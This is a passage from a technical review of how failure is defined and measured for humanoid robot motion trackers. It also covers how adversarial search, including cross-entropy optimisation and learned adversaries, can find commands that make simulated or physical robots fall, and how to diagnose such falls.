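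Kolesnichenko and colleagues describe SONIC's rule as a limit on height alone, and report two more rules. Their "no-fall" rule checks the pelvis's height and orientation but not the hands or feet. The "official" rule, which they took from SONIC's code, is stricter and also requires the feet to stay within 0.2 m of their reference positions on the floor. On 200 clips of walking and running, their tracker passed 99.0% under the height rule and 98.5% under the no-fall rule. The no-fall rule can be harder to pass because it also checks orientation. Two teams may therefore both report using "SONIC's rule" but disagree about whether the same rollout failed.

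SONIC's height limit also applies both above and below the reference. Like the rule that ends training runs early, it counts a run as a failure when the robot stays safely upright instead of following its reference into a deep squat. Memmesheimer and Behnke's rule counts only sinking below the reference, so the same run passes. A search that uses SONIC's rule as its target will report many such safe runs as failures.

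Purely relative rules can also miss real falls. If a planning error makes the reference tip over and the robot follows it to the floor, the robot's height and orientation still match the reference, so the run counts as a success under SONIC's rule. An adversary that edits references can easily produce such cases. To judge them, the team has to know whether the person giving the command wanted the robot on the floor.

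Memmesheimer and Behnke deal with this by excluding 128 descriptions of motions such as crawling and push-ups from their test of staying upright. They judge these by a second rule, which counts a motion as tracked if the robot's pelvis never sinks 0.30 m below the reference, its orientation stays within 45° of the reference, and its average joint error is below 0.3 radian. The two rules agreed on 98.4% of 33,472 rollouts of the remaining descriptions. The choice of rule therefore matters little for ordinary motions, but it may matter more in a search, which deliberately looks for unusual ones.

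### One crouch under six rules

An invented example shows how much the verdict can change. A G1 receives a reference motion that lowers the pelvis from 0.79 to 0.45 m in two seconds, with the trunk leaning 30°. The motion holds the crouch for two seconds, returns to standing over the next two, and stays still for two more. The pelvis follows the same smooth curve as in the pick-up example.

The robot follows the reference motion closely until 2.5 seconds, when one foot slips 25 cm backwards. It slumps onto its knees with its pelvis at 0.28 m and 50° from vertical, and it never gets up. This example assumes that the wrists and ankles stay within their height limits until the pelvis exceeds its limit.

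| Rule | Clip ends at 4 s, during the crouch | Clip runs to 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis below 0.5 m | Fails at 1.4 s | Fails at 1.4 s |
| Bu and colleagues | No fall | No fall |
| Memmesheimer and Behnke | Upright | Fallen at 5.4 s |
| SONIC's rule | Success | Fails at 4.7 s |
| No-fall rule, Kolesnichenko and colleagues | Success | Fails at 4.7 s |
| Official rule, Kolesnichenko and colleagues | Fails at 2.5 s | Fails at 2.5 s |

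The fixed threshold records a failure more than a second before anything goes wrong. Bu and colleagues' rule never records a fall, because the pelvis is low but not tilted enough. SONIC's rule, the no-fall rule and Memmesheimer and Behnke's rule all miss the slump at first, because the pelvis, at 0.28 m, is only 17 cm below the reference. They detect it once the reference stands up and the robot does not.

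The official rule detects the slip immediately, but it also penalises drift across the floor and would fail a robot that took a 25 cm step to avoid falling. Kolesnichenko and colleagues tested their tracker on 65 full-length clips from LAFAN1, a collection of long motion recordings. They report that it passed 27.7% of them under the no-fall rule and none under the official rule.

### Staying upright is not enough

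A robot can also stay upright without recovering. Li and colleagues studied how to add corrections to an existing controller so that it recovers from shoves. They warn that counting every run that lasts until a cutoff as a success overstates the success rate, because the robot may be upright but permanently behind its reference motion.

In their tests on a simulated humanoid from the CMU motion-tracking suite, which is a different body from the G1, a run succeeds only if it completes the whole motion. Its tracking error, which combines joint angles and body positions, must never exceed 0.3. The largest error in the last 100 steps, or three seconds, must also satisfy

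e_final ≤ min(0.15, e_nominal + 0.05)

where e_nominal is the largest error over the same steps in a run without a shove. For their first motion it was 0.03325, so the limit was 0.08325. The robot has to return almost to its normal accuracy. In the crouching example, a limit like this would probably catch the slump even if the clip ended at four seconds.

A motion entered the study only if the robot could pass the same test without being shoved. Only ten of the 115 clips screened qualified. Li and colleagues take this as a measure of how strict the test is, though some of the rest may be too hard for that controller. For their G1 experiments, they used only the height and tilt limits, and SONIC completed 12 of 13 motions. We can't rank the controllers from these two results because the robot, the clips and the test also differed.

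If the tracker already fails on a recorded clip, a failure after the adversary edits that clip can't be attributed to the edit. Checking the unmodified run first is just as useful when searching commands.

For each rollout, it makes sense to record separately whether the robot fell, whether it lost the reference, and whether it was back to normal at the end. A robot that steps sideways to save itself may lose the reference without falling, and a team would not want to train that behaviour away. The team should choose the limits that define these outcomes before the search begins, so that the search results can't influence them.

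The simulation should also keep running after the first failure. Bu and colleagues switched off the automatic reset after a fall, and Liu and colleagues saved the robot's full state, motor targets and foot contacts at every step. With such a record, a team can apply any of these rules later without rerunning the tracker.

### Measuring the starting rate

The starting rate should come from recordings that the tracker did not see in training. A collection may contain several takes of one movement or its mirror image, so a test recording can be nearly the same as a training one. Liu and colleagues keep duplicate motions together, in either the training set or the test set.

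The baseline also has to use the same simulator settings as the search and start each run the same way. Bu and colleagues place the robot in the first pose of the clip with zero velocity and fill the tracker's ten-step history with copies of that state. This start is easy to repeat, but it is abrupt for a clip that opens in mid-stride. If the search starts from saved walking states instead, some of the difference between its failure rate and the baseline may come from the starting states.

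The baseline should include sensor noise and delay too. Kolesnichenko and colleagues tested the first release of their tracker under different conditions, using 200 held-out clips per setting. Under the no-fall rule, success stayed at 98% or higher with three times the usual sensor noise, with motors at 70% strength, and with a 2 kg load. It was 98.5% with a 20 ms delay but 56.0% with a 40 ms delay. If the team had measured its baseline without delay and then searched with a 40 ms delay, it would have attributed falls caused by the delay to the adversary.

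A deterministic simulator gives the same result every time, so repeating a rollout is useful only if something changes between runs. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran each motion ten times with different errors added to the tracker's observations. Repeats like these identify motions on the edge of failure. If a tracker fails on a motion one time in ten, a single run will usually miss the problem, but ten independent runs have about a 65% chance of including at least one failure.

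Ten noisy runs of one motion give less information than ten different motions, so it is safer to calculate a success rate for each motion and then average over motions. Li and colleagues tested each motion with 48 small variations of shoves. They report counts without significance levels because the variations all test the same trained system and are not independent trials. As evidence of reliability, they offer two complete repetitions of the procedure.

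Retraining a tracker from a different random seed may also change its weaknesses. Kolesnichenko et al. and Wu et al. each trained with one seed, so the results for their own trackers apply to those particular networks and not to the training methods in general.

Every rate needs a confidence interval. Memmesheimer and Behnke use the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near 0 or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

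Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a robot completes 100 different crouches without falling, the interval for its fall rate runs from 0 to 3.7%. With 1,000 crouches and no falls, the upper end is 0.4%. A team that wants to detect a rise in the fall rate from 0.5% to 2% for one kind of motion therefore needs far more than 100 examples of that motion.

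### Two published starting rates

Kolesnichenko and colleagues report that the first release of SONIC-K1 succeeded on 97.4% of 1,985 held-out clips, judged by the height-only form of SONIC's rule. The clips came from the motions that had passed their automatic check. They ran the tracker in ten-second windows, without random variation in its actions, and used MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used in training.

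The Wilson interval for this result is 96.6% to 98.0%. The choice of rule changes the success rate by more than the width of that interval. On the same set of clips, success was 98.4% under the no-fall rule (about 32 failures) and 91.9% under the official rule (about 161 failures). SONIC's rule gives about 52 failures.

The other figure, from Wu and colleagues, is a 98.41% success rate for the released SONIC tracker on a simulated G1. They tested it on 8,802 motions from AMASS, a large collection of human motion capture, excluding recordings of people grasping objects. They ran each motion ten times with corrupted observations. The success test limited errors in orientation and in the height of the pelvis and extremities, with the height limits scaled to the robot's size. They measured tracking accuracy in separate runs that continued to the end of every motion.

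Treating each motion as one trial gives an interval of roughly 98.1% to 98.7%. Wu and colleagues used SONIC as a reference point for two trackers they trained on about 40 hours of motion. The tracker for the G1 reached 89.95%, and the one for a humanoid called Agile One reached 89.42%.

SONIC's higher rate (98.41% against 97.4%) does not show that it is the better tracker. Kolesnichenko and colleagues kept the 0.25 m limit for the K1, although it is a larger share of the smaller robot's height, while Wu and colleagues scaled theirs to the robot's size. The clips, noise and run lengths also differed.

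### What an average hides

A tracker can have a high average success rate and still fail almost every time on one kind of motion. Liu and colleagues tested SONIC in one simulator, using SONIC's failure rule, on four groups of motion that none of the trackers had trained on.

| Group | SONIC's success rate | Share of all clips |
|---|---|---|
| Daily movement, such as walking and turning | 93.8% | 39% |
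| Highly dynamic movement, such as jumps and kicks | 82.1% | 11% |
| Movement involving objects or surroundings | 97.6% | 44% |
| Movement on the ground, such as kneeling and rolling | 20.1% | 6% |

SONIC's overall success rate, weighted by the number of clips, is about 89%, even though it fails on four out of five ground motions. Liu and colleagues had removed segments with unexplained floating or with bodies passing through the floor, so those flaws should not account for the ground failures. The ground group is small, though. The tenth of its clips set aside for testing is about 160, which gives an interval of roughly 15% to 27% for its success rate. Some motions fail even more consistently than the group's average.

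Clip length also affects the measured failure rate. When Kolesnichenko and colleagues cut LAFAN1 into ten-second windows, their tracker passed 70.6% of them, compared with 18.5% of the 65 full clips. A full clip contains about 21 windows, so if each window carried the same independent risk, fewer than one clip in a thousand would succeed. The failures must therefore cluster in certain clips. A rate per clip is hard to interpret without the clip length, and also reporting falls per minute of motion makes it clearer.

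Average tracking error can also mislead if it leaves out failed runs, because that removes many of the largest errors. Kolesnichenko and colleagues calculate it only over successful runs. On LAFAN1, the error was 31.9 mm for the windows and 28.1 mm for the full clips, even though far more of the full clips failed.

Completion rate doesn't measure quality. On ground motions, the tracker Humanoid-GPT completed 32.9% and SONIC completed 20.1%. But SONIC scored slightly higher on a measure that Liu and colleagues trained to predict which of two rollouts robotics researchers would prefer. Those researchers looked first for failures and loss of balance, then for jitter and sliding feet.

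### Why published rates cannot be ranked

The same tracker can have very different failure rates in different papers. Bu and colleagues ran the released SONIC on 1,000 AMASS sequences, and it fell on 7.1% of them. Wu and colleagues' figure implies a failure rate of 1.6%, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

Bu and colleagues report the higher failure rate even though they count only falls, while Wu and colleagues also count lost references. However, Bu and colleagues' rule counts a robot as fallen when it correctly lies down. They also converted the motions to the G1 themselves, played each one once from start to finish, and used a flat floor even when the original motion involved stairs or furniture. Neither paper isolates the effect of these choices.

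Bu and colleagues found that SONIC's fall rate ranged from 0% to 63.64% across nine motion collections. The highest rate was on LAFAN1, which has 77 long sequences. The 0% came from their own collection, which they built by keeping only motions that a tracker had already executed in simulation. They caution that these rates don't provide a controlled ranking of the collections, because the clips and their preparation differed.

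GMT's completion rate varies even more, from 88.7% of motions in Xu and colleagues' teleoperation tests with clean input to 17.0% of the daily movements in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Those daily clips last 33 seconds on average, about twice as long as the clips in the other groups, which may explain part of the difference. Some teams also make tests harder on purpose. For one test set, *Learning Expressive and Compositional Motion Representation via Spectral Skills* describes dropping the easiest quarter of the remaining clips, judged by pelvis height, speed and foot height.

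Even results from the same paper may not be comparable. SONIC-K1's first release passed 56.0% of clips with a 40 ms delay alone, and 76.7% with the same delay plus sensor noise and the robot's real torque limits. The two tests also used different rules for passing and different numbers of clips, so the noise and torque limits alone can't explain the difference.

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. Kolesnichenko and colleagues, for example, tested both releases of their tracker on the same clips under the same conditions. To measure what its search adds, a team can keep the tracker, the simulator and the failure rule fixed and change only how it chooses the commands.

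## Searching for commands that cause a fall

The most thorough published search for commands that make a robot fall was done on a four-legged robot. The only direct study of velocity commands for humanoids used simulation.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Let θ be the numbers that define a command, such as the nine that describe the pick-up crouch. Software turns θ into c, the sequence that the tracker receives. The search looks for the θ that maximises

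E[S(θ, s₀, ω)]

Here S is a failure score, s₀ is the robot's starting state, and ω stands for everything random in the rollout, such as sensor noise. E means the average over starting states and noise. Three kinds of limit apply:

- Range: θ_min ≤ θ ≤ θ_max, for example a pelvis height of at least 0.40 m.
- Smoothness: |c_{t+1} − c_t| ≤ r Δt, where Δt is the time between steps and r is the fastest change allowed.
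- Plausibility: D(c, c_log) ≤ d, where D measures how far the command is from a logged one.

A search can also favor plausible commands. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, a method that uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. To apply it to commands, a team would need to estimate from its logs how often each kind of command occurs.

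The score needs more detail than "fell" or "did not fall". If none of the first 64 commands topples the robot, a yes-or-no score gives all of them zero, and the search can't tell which came closest. One possible graded score is

S = max over t of max[(h_ref − h) / 0.30 m, (α − α_ref) / 60°]

where h is the height of the pelvis, α is its tilt from vertical, and "ref" marks the reference values. A robot whose pelvis sinks 12 cm below the reference, and which tilts 15° more than the reference, scores 0.4. If the pelvis sinks 24 cm, the score is 0.8. The failure rule that the team chose beforehand still decides which runs count as falls, and the score only steers the search.

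A score based on tracking error would steer it towards large errors that aren't falls, such as SONIC's very short side steps.

### Commands that ask for a fall

The easiest way to get a high score may be to command a fall. If the score measures only how low the pelvis is and how far it tilts, the search can generate a reference that tips the trunk to horizontal and drops the pelvis to the floor, and a good tracker will follow it. This trivial solution reveals nothing about the tracker's weaknesses.

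Scoring the robot relative to its reference removes references that simply fall over, because a robot that follows one exactly scores zero. But a reference can still score highly when no controller could follow it. For example, a reference might lean 50° forward from the ankles and stay there. The robot's centre of mass would be far in front of its toes in that pose, so it would fall further than the reference.

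The search therefore has to check each reference before running it. For tasks that should leave the robot standing, a workable check has two parts. Every reference must end in a standing pose and hold it for two seconds, so that the robot is clearly meant to finish standing. And whenever the reference is almost still, its centre of mass must be above the area covered by the feet. The second condition can't apply to fast movement, because a walking robot's centre of mass regularly passes outside that area. Some impossible references will still get through, and the team has to identify them after the search.

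If the robot is already toppling in a saved starting state, every command run from that state will appear to cause a fall. Running a "stand still" command from each saved state first will identify these states.

The search should also start only from unedited commands that the tracker already follows reliably.

### Random sampling

Random sampling draws every command independently from the allowed space. If a fraction p of the commands cause a fall, the chance of finding at least one in N rollouts is

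1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,280 rollouts, success is almost certain when p is 1%. The chance of success is 72% when p is 0.1%, and 12% when p is 0.01%.

The share of randomly sampled commands that end in a fall is also an estimate of p, which measures how common falls are. A guided search can't provide that estimate because it is designed to run more of the dangerous commands.

Guiding the search can expose rare faults that random tests miss. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares two versions of a surgical robot's controller, one with a defect that appeared only when two motors approached their physical limits and one with that defect repaired. Each combination of controller version and search method got four runs of 4,603 simulations. The two versions failed almost equally often under random testing. A genetic algorithm, which mutates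 and recombines the most promising tests, concentrated on conditions where failures were common, and the defective version failed about 1.8 percentage points more often than the repaired one under those tests.

That advantage depends on the system. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) proved that all methods that choose from the same tests perform equally well when averaged over all conceivable systems, with each system equally likely. The methods can differ in the order in which they try the tests or in the probability of choosing each one.

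The average includes systems in which similar commands have unrelated outcomes. Real trackers are probably more regular, so if a robot almost falls in one crouch, a slightly deeper crouch is a sensible next test. Guided search relies on this regularity. A team can check for it by comparing guided search with random sampling on the same tracker, using the same number of rollouts for each.

### The cross-entropy method on one motion

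The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over commands and, after each round, shifts it towards the commands that scored highest. It fixes each whole command before the rollout starts, so the command cannot change in response to what the robot does.

For the pick-up crouch, a search with 64 candidates per round could work like this:

1. Set the mean of each of the nine quantities to the middle of its logged range, and its standard deviation to a quarter of the range.
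2. Draw 64 commands from normal distributions with these means and standard deviations. Replace any command that breaks a limit or fails the check for references that ask for a fall.
3. Turn each command into a reference motion, run the tracker on it, and calculate its failure score.
4. Select the eight commands with the highest scores, called the elites.
5. Move each mean and standard deviation halfway towards the elites' values.
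6. Repeat from step 2 for 20 rounds, saving every rollout that ends in a fall.

Step 5 uses the formulas

μ_new = 0.5 μ + 0.5 μ_elite

σ_new = 0.5 σ + 0.5 σ_elite

The invented numbers below show one update of the means.

| Quantity | Mean in round 1 | Mean of the eight elites | Mean in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to crouch | 2.25 s | 1.75 s | 2.00 s |
| Forward lean of the trunk | 25° | 33° | 29° |
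| Sideways distance between the feet | 0.25 m | 0.23 m | 0.24 m |
| Hand target, distance to either side | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |

In this example, the search is moving towards faster crouches with more lean and a narrower stance. The sideways position of the hand seems to make little difference. If the eight elites have a standard deviation of 0.20 s in crouching time, the search's standard deviation shrinks from 0.375 to about 0.29 s, so the next 64 crouching times are closer together. A minimum standard deviation keeps the search from narrowing too early.

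The whole search takes 64 × 20 = 1,280 rollouts. At three CPU-seconds each, they would take 64 CPU-minutes, or about four minutes on 16 processor cores. Running each command five times with different noise would take 320 CPU-minutes, and searching around 200 different motions with one run per command would take about 213 CPU-hours. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for searches of this size.

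Li and colleagues ran an even smaller search with SONIC on a simulated G1, but they were looking for corrections that would keep the robot from falling after a shove rather than commands that would topple it. Each correction consisted of 29 numbers. In each of eight rounds, the search tried eight corrections, kept the best two, and moved the mean halfway towards them, so it needed only 64 rollouts per shove. They then tested 64 candidates on seven slightly different shoves each, to avoid keeping a correction that worked for only one exact shove.

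### Checking what the search found

Noise can make the robot fall even on an ordinary command. If this happens in 0.5% of rollouts, a search with 1,280 rollouts will include about six such falls. Rerunning each failed command ten times with fresh noise shows which ones reliably topple the robot.

The next step is to find how small the change can be. Let θ_safe be the unedited command and θ_fall one that reliably causes a fall. The team can run the commands in between:

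θ(λ) = θ_safe + λ(θ_fall − θ_safe), with λ = 0.1, 0.2, … 1

The smallest λ that topples the robot shows how close the failure is to normal use. Li and colleagues do something similar with shoves, increasing the strength until the controller fails and then narrowing the interval between success and failure. They do not assume that every stronger shove also causes a failure. Larger values of λ may not always topple the robot either, so testing all ten steps is safer than repeatedly halving the interval.

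A single search usually produces many versions of the same fall. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends grouping failures by cause, so that repeated variants don't look like broad coverage. Fifty crouches in which the robot tips over its toes would then count as one finding. To find other kinds of falls, testers can restart the search from different motions or exclude the region they have already explored.

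### An adversary that reacts to the robot

A learned adversary is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input at every step and outputs the next command. Unlike a fixed command, its commands can be timed for when the robot has one foot in the air. The adversary is trained by reinforcement learning, like the tracker, but is rewarded when the robot performs poorly. The tracker's network stays unchanged while the adversary trains.

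Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained such adversaries against two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Both controllers follow velocity commands. The simpler one uses current measurements of the body and joints. The stronger one also uses terrain measurements and a memory of recent states, and it was part of the winning system in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground environments.

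The adversary could send velocity commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and apply forces to its feet. At each step, its reward was

r = −1 + c₁ g_z + c₂(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ_j max(|τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1, 0)

The −1 applies until the robot fails, so the adversary gains by causing a failure quickly. The quantity g_z is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over. The ω terms measure how fast the body rolls and pitches, and the last term grows when a joint's torque exceeds its limit. To cause falls, Shi and colleagues set c₁ to 0.1, c₂ to 0.05 and c₃ to 5.

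They also had to stop the adversary from flipping its output between extremes at every opportunity. Their training objective subtracts a penalty:

λ Π_i ‖W_i‖_∞

W_i is the weight matrix of layer i in the adversary's network. Each matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output. The penalty multiplies these norms together, and their product caps how much the adversary's output can change when its input changes slightly. Without the penalty, the attacks jumped back and forth between the limits. Adding it made them smooth, and they looked more like real sensor errors.

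Shi and colleagues then changed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered.

| Reward | Training rounds until it settled | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's own reward | 320 | No |
| Without the −1 for each step | 280 | No |
| Without the tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |

An adversary that only minimised the controller's reward made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall. The controller's reward is zero after a fall, whereas a robot that keeps walking badly keeps collecting penalties, so the adversary did better by leaving it upright. Scoring commands by the tracker's own training reward risks the same outcome. The tilt, shaking and torque terms were not essential, but training took almost three times as long without either group.

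### Commands alone were not enough

In the attack on the stronger controller, the adversary could command forward and sideways velocities from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s and turning rates from −0.5 to 0.5 rad/s. Orientation errors could be up to 3° and foot forces up to 15 N. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

The forward command can therefore change by at most 0.05 m/s every 0.02 seconds, or 2.5 m/s². A full reversal, from 0.5 m/s forwards to 0.5 m/s backwards, is a change of 1 m/s, so it takes at least 0.4 seconds.

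Within these limits, velocity commands, orientation errors and forces did not make the robot fall when applied separately to the stronger controller. Any two of them together did, and so did all three.

This is the most relevant result so far for anyone searching for dangerous commands. A search that runs every rollout with perfect sensors and no outside forces may find no falls, even though the same commands would topple a robot with a small error in its estimate of which way is down. When a robot does fall, the command may be only part of the cause. A search should therefore include realistic sensor errors and pushes, then rerun each fall without them to check whether the command alone was enough to cause it.

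Shi and colleagues report only whether each combination caused a fall, so readers cannot tell how close the commands alone came to causing one. Faster speeds or sharper reversals might have made the robot fall.

The team also ran the attack on a physical ANYmal, using commands and orientation errors but no forces, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, and the physical test was stopped early to protect the hardware. With errors of up to 2°, it stayed upright in both. Motion capture on flat indoor ground showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3°.

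In simulation, an adversary with access to terrain measurements could also use commands to exploit the surroundings. Near the edge of some stairs, it turned the robot and then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

### Random pushes and human testers

Shi and colleagues compared their adversary with four standard push tests on the simpler controller. The robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s in simulation, and each test applied up to 100 N to its body along each axis. The tests used constant pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes at full strength in random directions, and short impacts. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with forces in the same range, caused a fall every time.

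One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried to topple a simulated robot running the simpler controller. Each volunteer learned the controls and then had five minutes to make the robot fall, using joysticks to push it and change its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded. In their attacks, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. Against a learned adversary, it lasted 1.38 seconds and fell more violently.

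To make the comparison fairer, this adversary received no joint measurements and could change its output only five times a second. It still had all of its training to learn from, while the volunteers had five minutes. The result shows that a short manual test can easily miss a weakness, but not that an experienced tester with more time would miss it too. It also doesn't show how well people would do with commands alone, because the volunteers could also push the robot.

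### Fine-tuning and attacking again

After finding weaknesses, Shi and colleagues trained the stronger controller further. During this fine-tuning, a simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of ordinary random disturbances. They kept this chance low because constant attacks can make a controller overcautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned controller, and none could topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot also resisted the attacks while an operator pushed it. Fine-tuning changed the average error in following velocity commands by no more than 0.008 m/s on the four kinds of terrain compared, so the controller became more robust with little loss of accuracy.

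Training a new adversary after fine-tuning matters because the old one exploits only the old weakness. In a test on the simpler controller, the first adversary could push the robot to only one side. After the controller was fine-tuned against those pushes, a new adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing towards the other side.

Each adversary also tends to settle on one strategy. By changing the reward weights, Shi and colleagues produced attacks that made the robot's body hit its leg, or overloaded a knee motor, instead of causing a fall. They acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

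### Why a failed search proves no safety

A search may find no falls because no command within its limits causes one, or because it ran too few rollouts, used a poor score, or got stuck in a region of harmless commands. If Shi and colleagues had stopped after their 1,000 push trials without a fall, readers could easily have mistaken the result for evidence that the controller was safe.

In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) searched for constant errors in motor torque that would disrupt two simple simulated robots, a four-legged one and a humanoid. They used random sampling, an estimate of the score's slope, and differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. On the four-legged robot, differential evolution found the most damaging errors, and errors of 30% or more greatly reduced the walking reward.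 On the humanoid, errors of up to 50% made no clear difference. Otomo and colleagues concluded that the humanoid was robust, but their search may have missed errors that would disrupt it.

Their result shows only that three searches found no harmful torque error that stayed constant over time. Errors that changed with each step could still have made the humanoid fall. The searches also minimised the walking reward rather than targeting falls, and Shi and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of objective can matter.

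Random sampling does support a limited claim about safety. If N independent random commands cause no fall, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most ε, provided that

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Weng and colleagues give this formula for sets of starting states, and the same reasoning applies to commands. For a failure probability of 2% and 99.9% confidence, N is 342. At that failure rate, a robot that executes 100 commands a day could fall twice a day on average. The result also applies only to commands drawn the same way as those in the test. The 1,280 rollouts of a cross-entropy search can't count toward N, because the commands in each round depend on the scores from earlier rounds.

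Weng and colleagues warn that a robot can pass a harsher test and fail a milder one if testers judge harshness by the size of the disturbance or by how often robots fail. For example, a robot that stays upright through a sudden reversal may still fall during a slow turn.

It is hard to predict which way Shi and colleagues' result would change for humanoids. A humanoid stands on two feet with a high centre of mass, so commands alone might be enough to topple it. A reference motion also leaves the controller less freedom than ANYmal's velocity commands do. But Otomo and colleagues' four-legged robot was the more fragile of their two, so the number of legs alone doesn't determine how fragile a robot is. The result also depends on the training, the limits on the command and the quality of the search.

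### Direct searches on humanoids

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) did the closest published work on humanoid commands, in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*. They tested walking controllers in simulation for Digit, a humanoid with arms, and Cassie, a two-legged robot, to map which changes of speed the robot could make under each controller without falling.

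One search method starts with a grid of candidate situations, each combining the robot's current speed with a newly commanded one. It picks a situation at random and runs the robot for up to ten seconds. If the robot falls, the method removes that situation and any others known to lead to it, then tests nearby situations before the rest. It stops after 342 safe runs in a row. For one controller on the Digit robot, it needed about 619 runs on average, of which about 116 ended in a fall or failed to start properly. The method focuses on situations near known failures, but it does not optimise commands to be as harmful as possible.

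The maps showed that two controllers built on the same principle, one for Cassie and one for Digit, had safe regions of similar size, but one handled abrupt acceleration and the other abrupt braking. A single failure rate would not show this difference.

In a second test, the commanded speed switched back and forth between the lowest and highest speeds the controller could follow. One Cassie controller survived slow switching because it had time to complete each change. It also survived very fast switching because it hardly responded and kept its current speed. It fell at frequencies in between, so testing only the slowest and fastest switching would have missed the falls.

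In the first test, the best Digit controller handled every speed change within its range when the changes came one at a time. Under repeated switching, it fell from some states in which it was slowing down. Velocity commands alone could therefore make a simulated humanoid fall, even when it could follow each speed individually.

This doesn't contradict the ANYmal result. Weng and colleagues let the commanded speed jump instantly, while Shi and colleagues limited how fast it could change. The robots and controllers also differed, so there is no way to tell which difference mattered most.

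Weng and colleagues also mention that, to their knowledge, repeatedly moving the speed joystick back and forth could make a real Digit fall when it used the manufacturer's controller. They give no measurements and add that a later software update seems to have fixed the problem.

The closest example of a learned adversary on a humanoid is in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The adversary attacked two kinds of controller for the Unitree G1, one that follows velocity commands over rough terrain and one that tracks whole-body reference motions. It disturbed sensor readings, motor targets, joint stiffness and damping, and torques, but the paper describes no attack on the commands.

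Their adversary also decides when to attack. It receives a fixed penalty λ for each step it attacks, so it learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable. When the simulated robot walked on flat ground towards stairs, the adversary did nothing until the robot was about to climb, and then a few small disturbances made it fall. The adversary also attacked more often during dances than during simple walking.

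Controllers trained with ordinary random disturbances succeeded 94.4% of the time against random test disturbances, but 0% of the time against a learned adversary limited to the same range. A learned adversary would also suit a command search. Penalising each edited frame would favour references that are normal except for one badly timed step.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a framework that trains a humanoid's upper and lower body as opponents, with the upper body learning to track movements and the lower body learning to track a walking speed. This is close to searching for arm movements that disturb the legs, although the framework's purpose is to train a steadier robot.

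### An experiment on reference motions

No published study appears to optimise reference motions to make a humanoid fall, whether under the name of falsification, stress testing, failure discovery or adversarial motion. The tools for such a study already exist. A team could run the released SONIC tracker on a simulated G1, choose 200 recorded motions that SONIC did not train on, and keep only those that the tracker completes in all ten noisy runs.

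The search would then apply the smooth edits described earlier, using about 30 numbers per motion. Every edited reference would have to end in a stable stand and stay within limits taken from logged commands. Random sampling and the cross-entropy method would each use 1,280 rollouts per motion. At three CPU-seconds per rollout, the two methods together would need about 427 CPU-hours for all the motions.

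The main result would be how many motions each method finds a reliable fall for, for example one that recurs in at least eight of ten new runs. The team should also report the smallest edit that causes a fall and the number of different causes of falls. If the cross-entropy method found falls in many more motions than random sampling, guided search would be worth using on this tracker.

A second part could repeat Shi and colleagues' comparison on the humanoid. The adversary would control the reference alone, the orientation error alone, outside forces alone, and then each combination. This would test whether a bad reference can topple a humanoid by itself or only in combination with another fault.

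The team could then test a physical robot attached to a safety hoist, running a small set of edited motions that caused falls in simulation, mixed with equally large edits that did not. The operator should not know which are which. If the edits that caused simulated falls make the robot lose its balance more often than the others, the simulated search can help predict real falls.

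## Telling an impossible command from a weak controller

When a search finds a command that reliably topples the robot, the team has to find out why before choosing a fix. If the command is physically impossible, the team would block it. If the software converted a reasonable movement badly, they would repair the conversion, and if the tracker is too weak, they would train it further.

To diagnose a fall, the team replays it, varies the starting state, checks joint and torque limits, checks balance and contact, repairs the conversion, and finally tries another controller. This order is a proposal that combines tests different groups ran for other purposes. No published study appears to have diagnosed the results of a command search this way. The evidence comes from humanoids, nearly all of it in simulation.

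### What one success proves

Roux, De Matteïs and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos*, define the feasible motions of a robot as a set:

F = {Q : sim(U, s₀) = Q for some U}

Q is the robot's whole trajectory, U is a sequence of joint targets, and sim is the simulator running from the starting state s₀. A single U that produces Q proves that Q is feasible. In practice, the team accepts any trajectory within a stated error of Q.

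Proving that a command is impossible means ruling out every possible sequence of joint targets. A tracker running at 50 Hz sends 1,450 joint targets per second to a robot with 29 joints, so a thousand failed attempts leave almost all sequences untried and don't prove that the command is impossible. Only an argument from physics can do that, such as showing that the motion needs more torque than the motors can produce.

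The proof of feasibility also holds only for one simulator, one starting state and one robot model, as the K1's overly strong simulated knees showed.

### Replay the fall, then change the start

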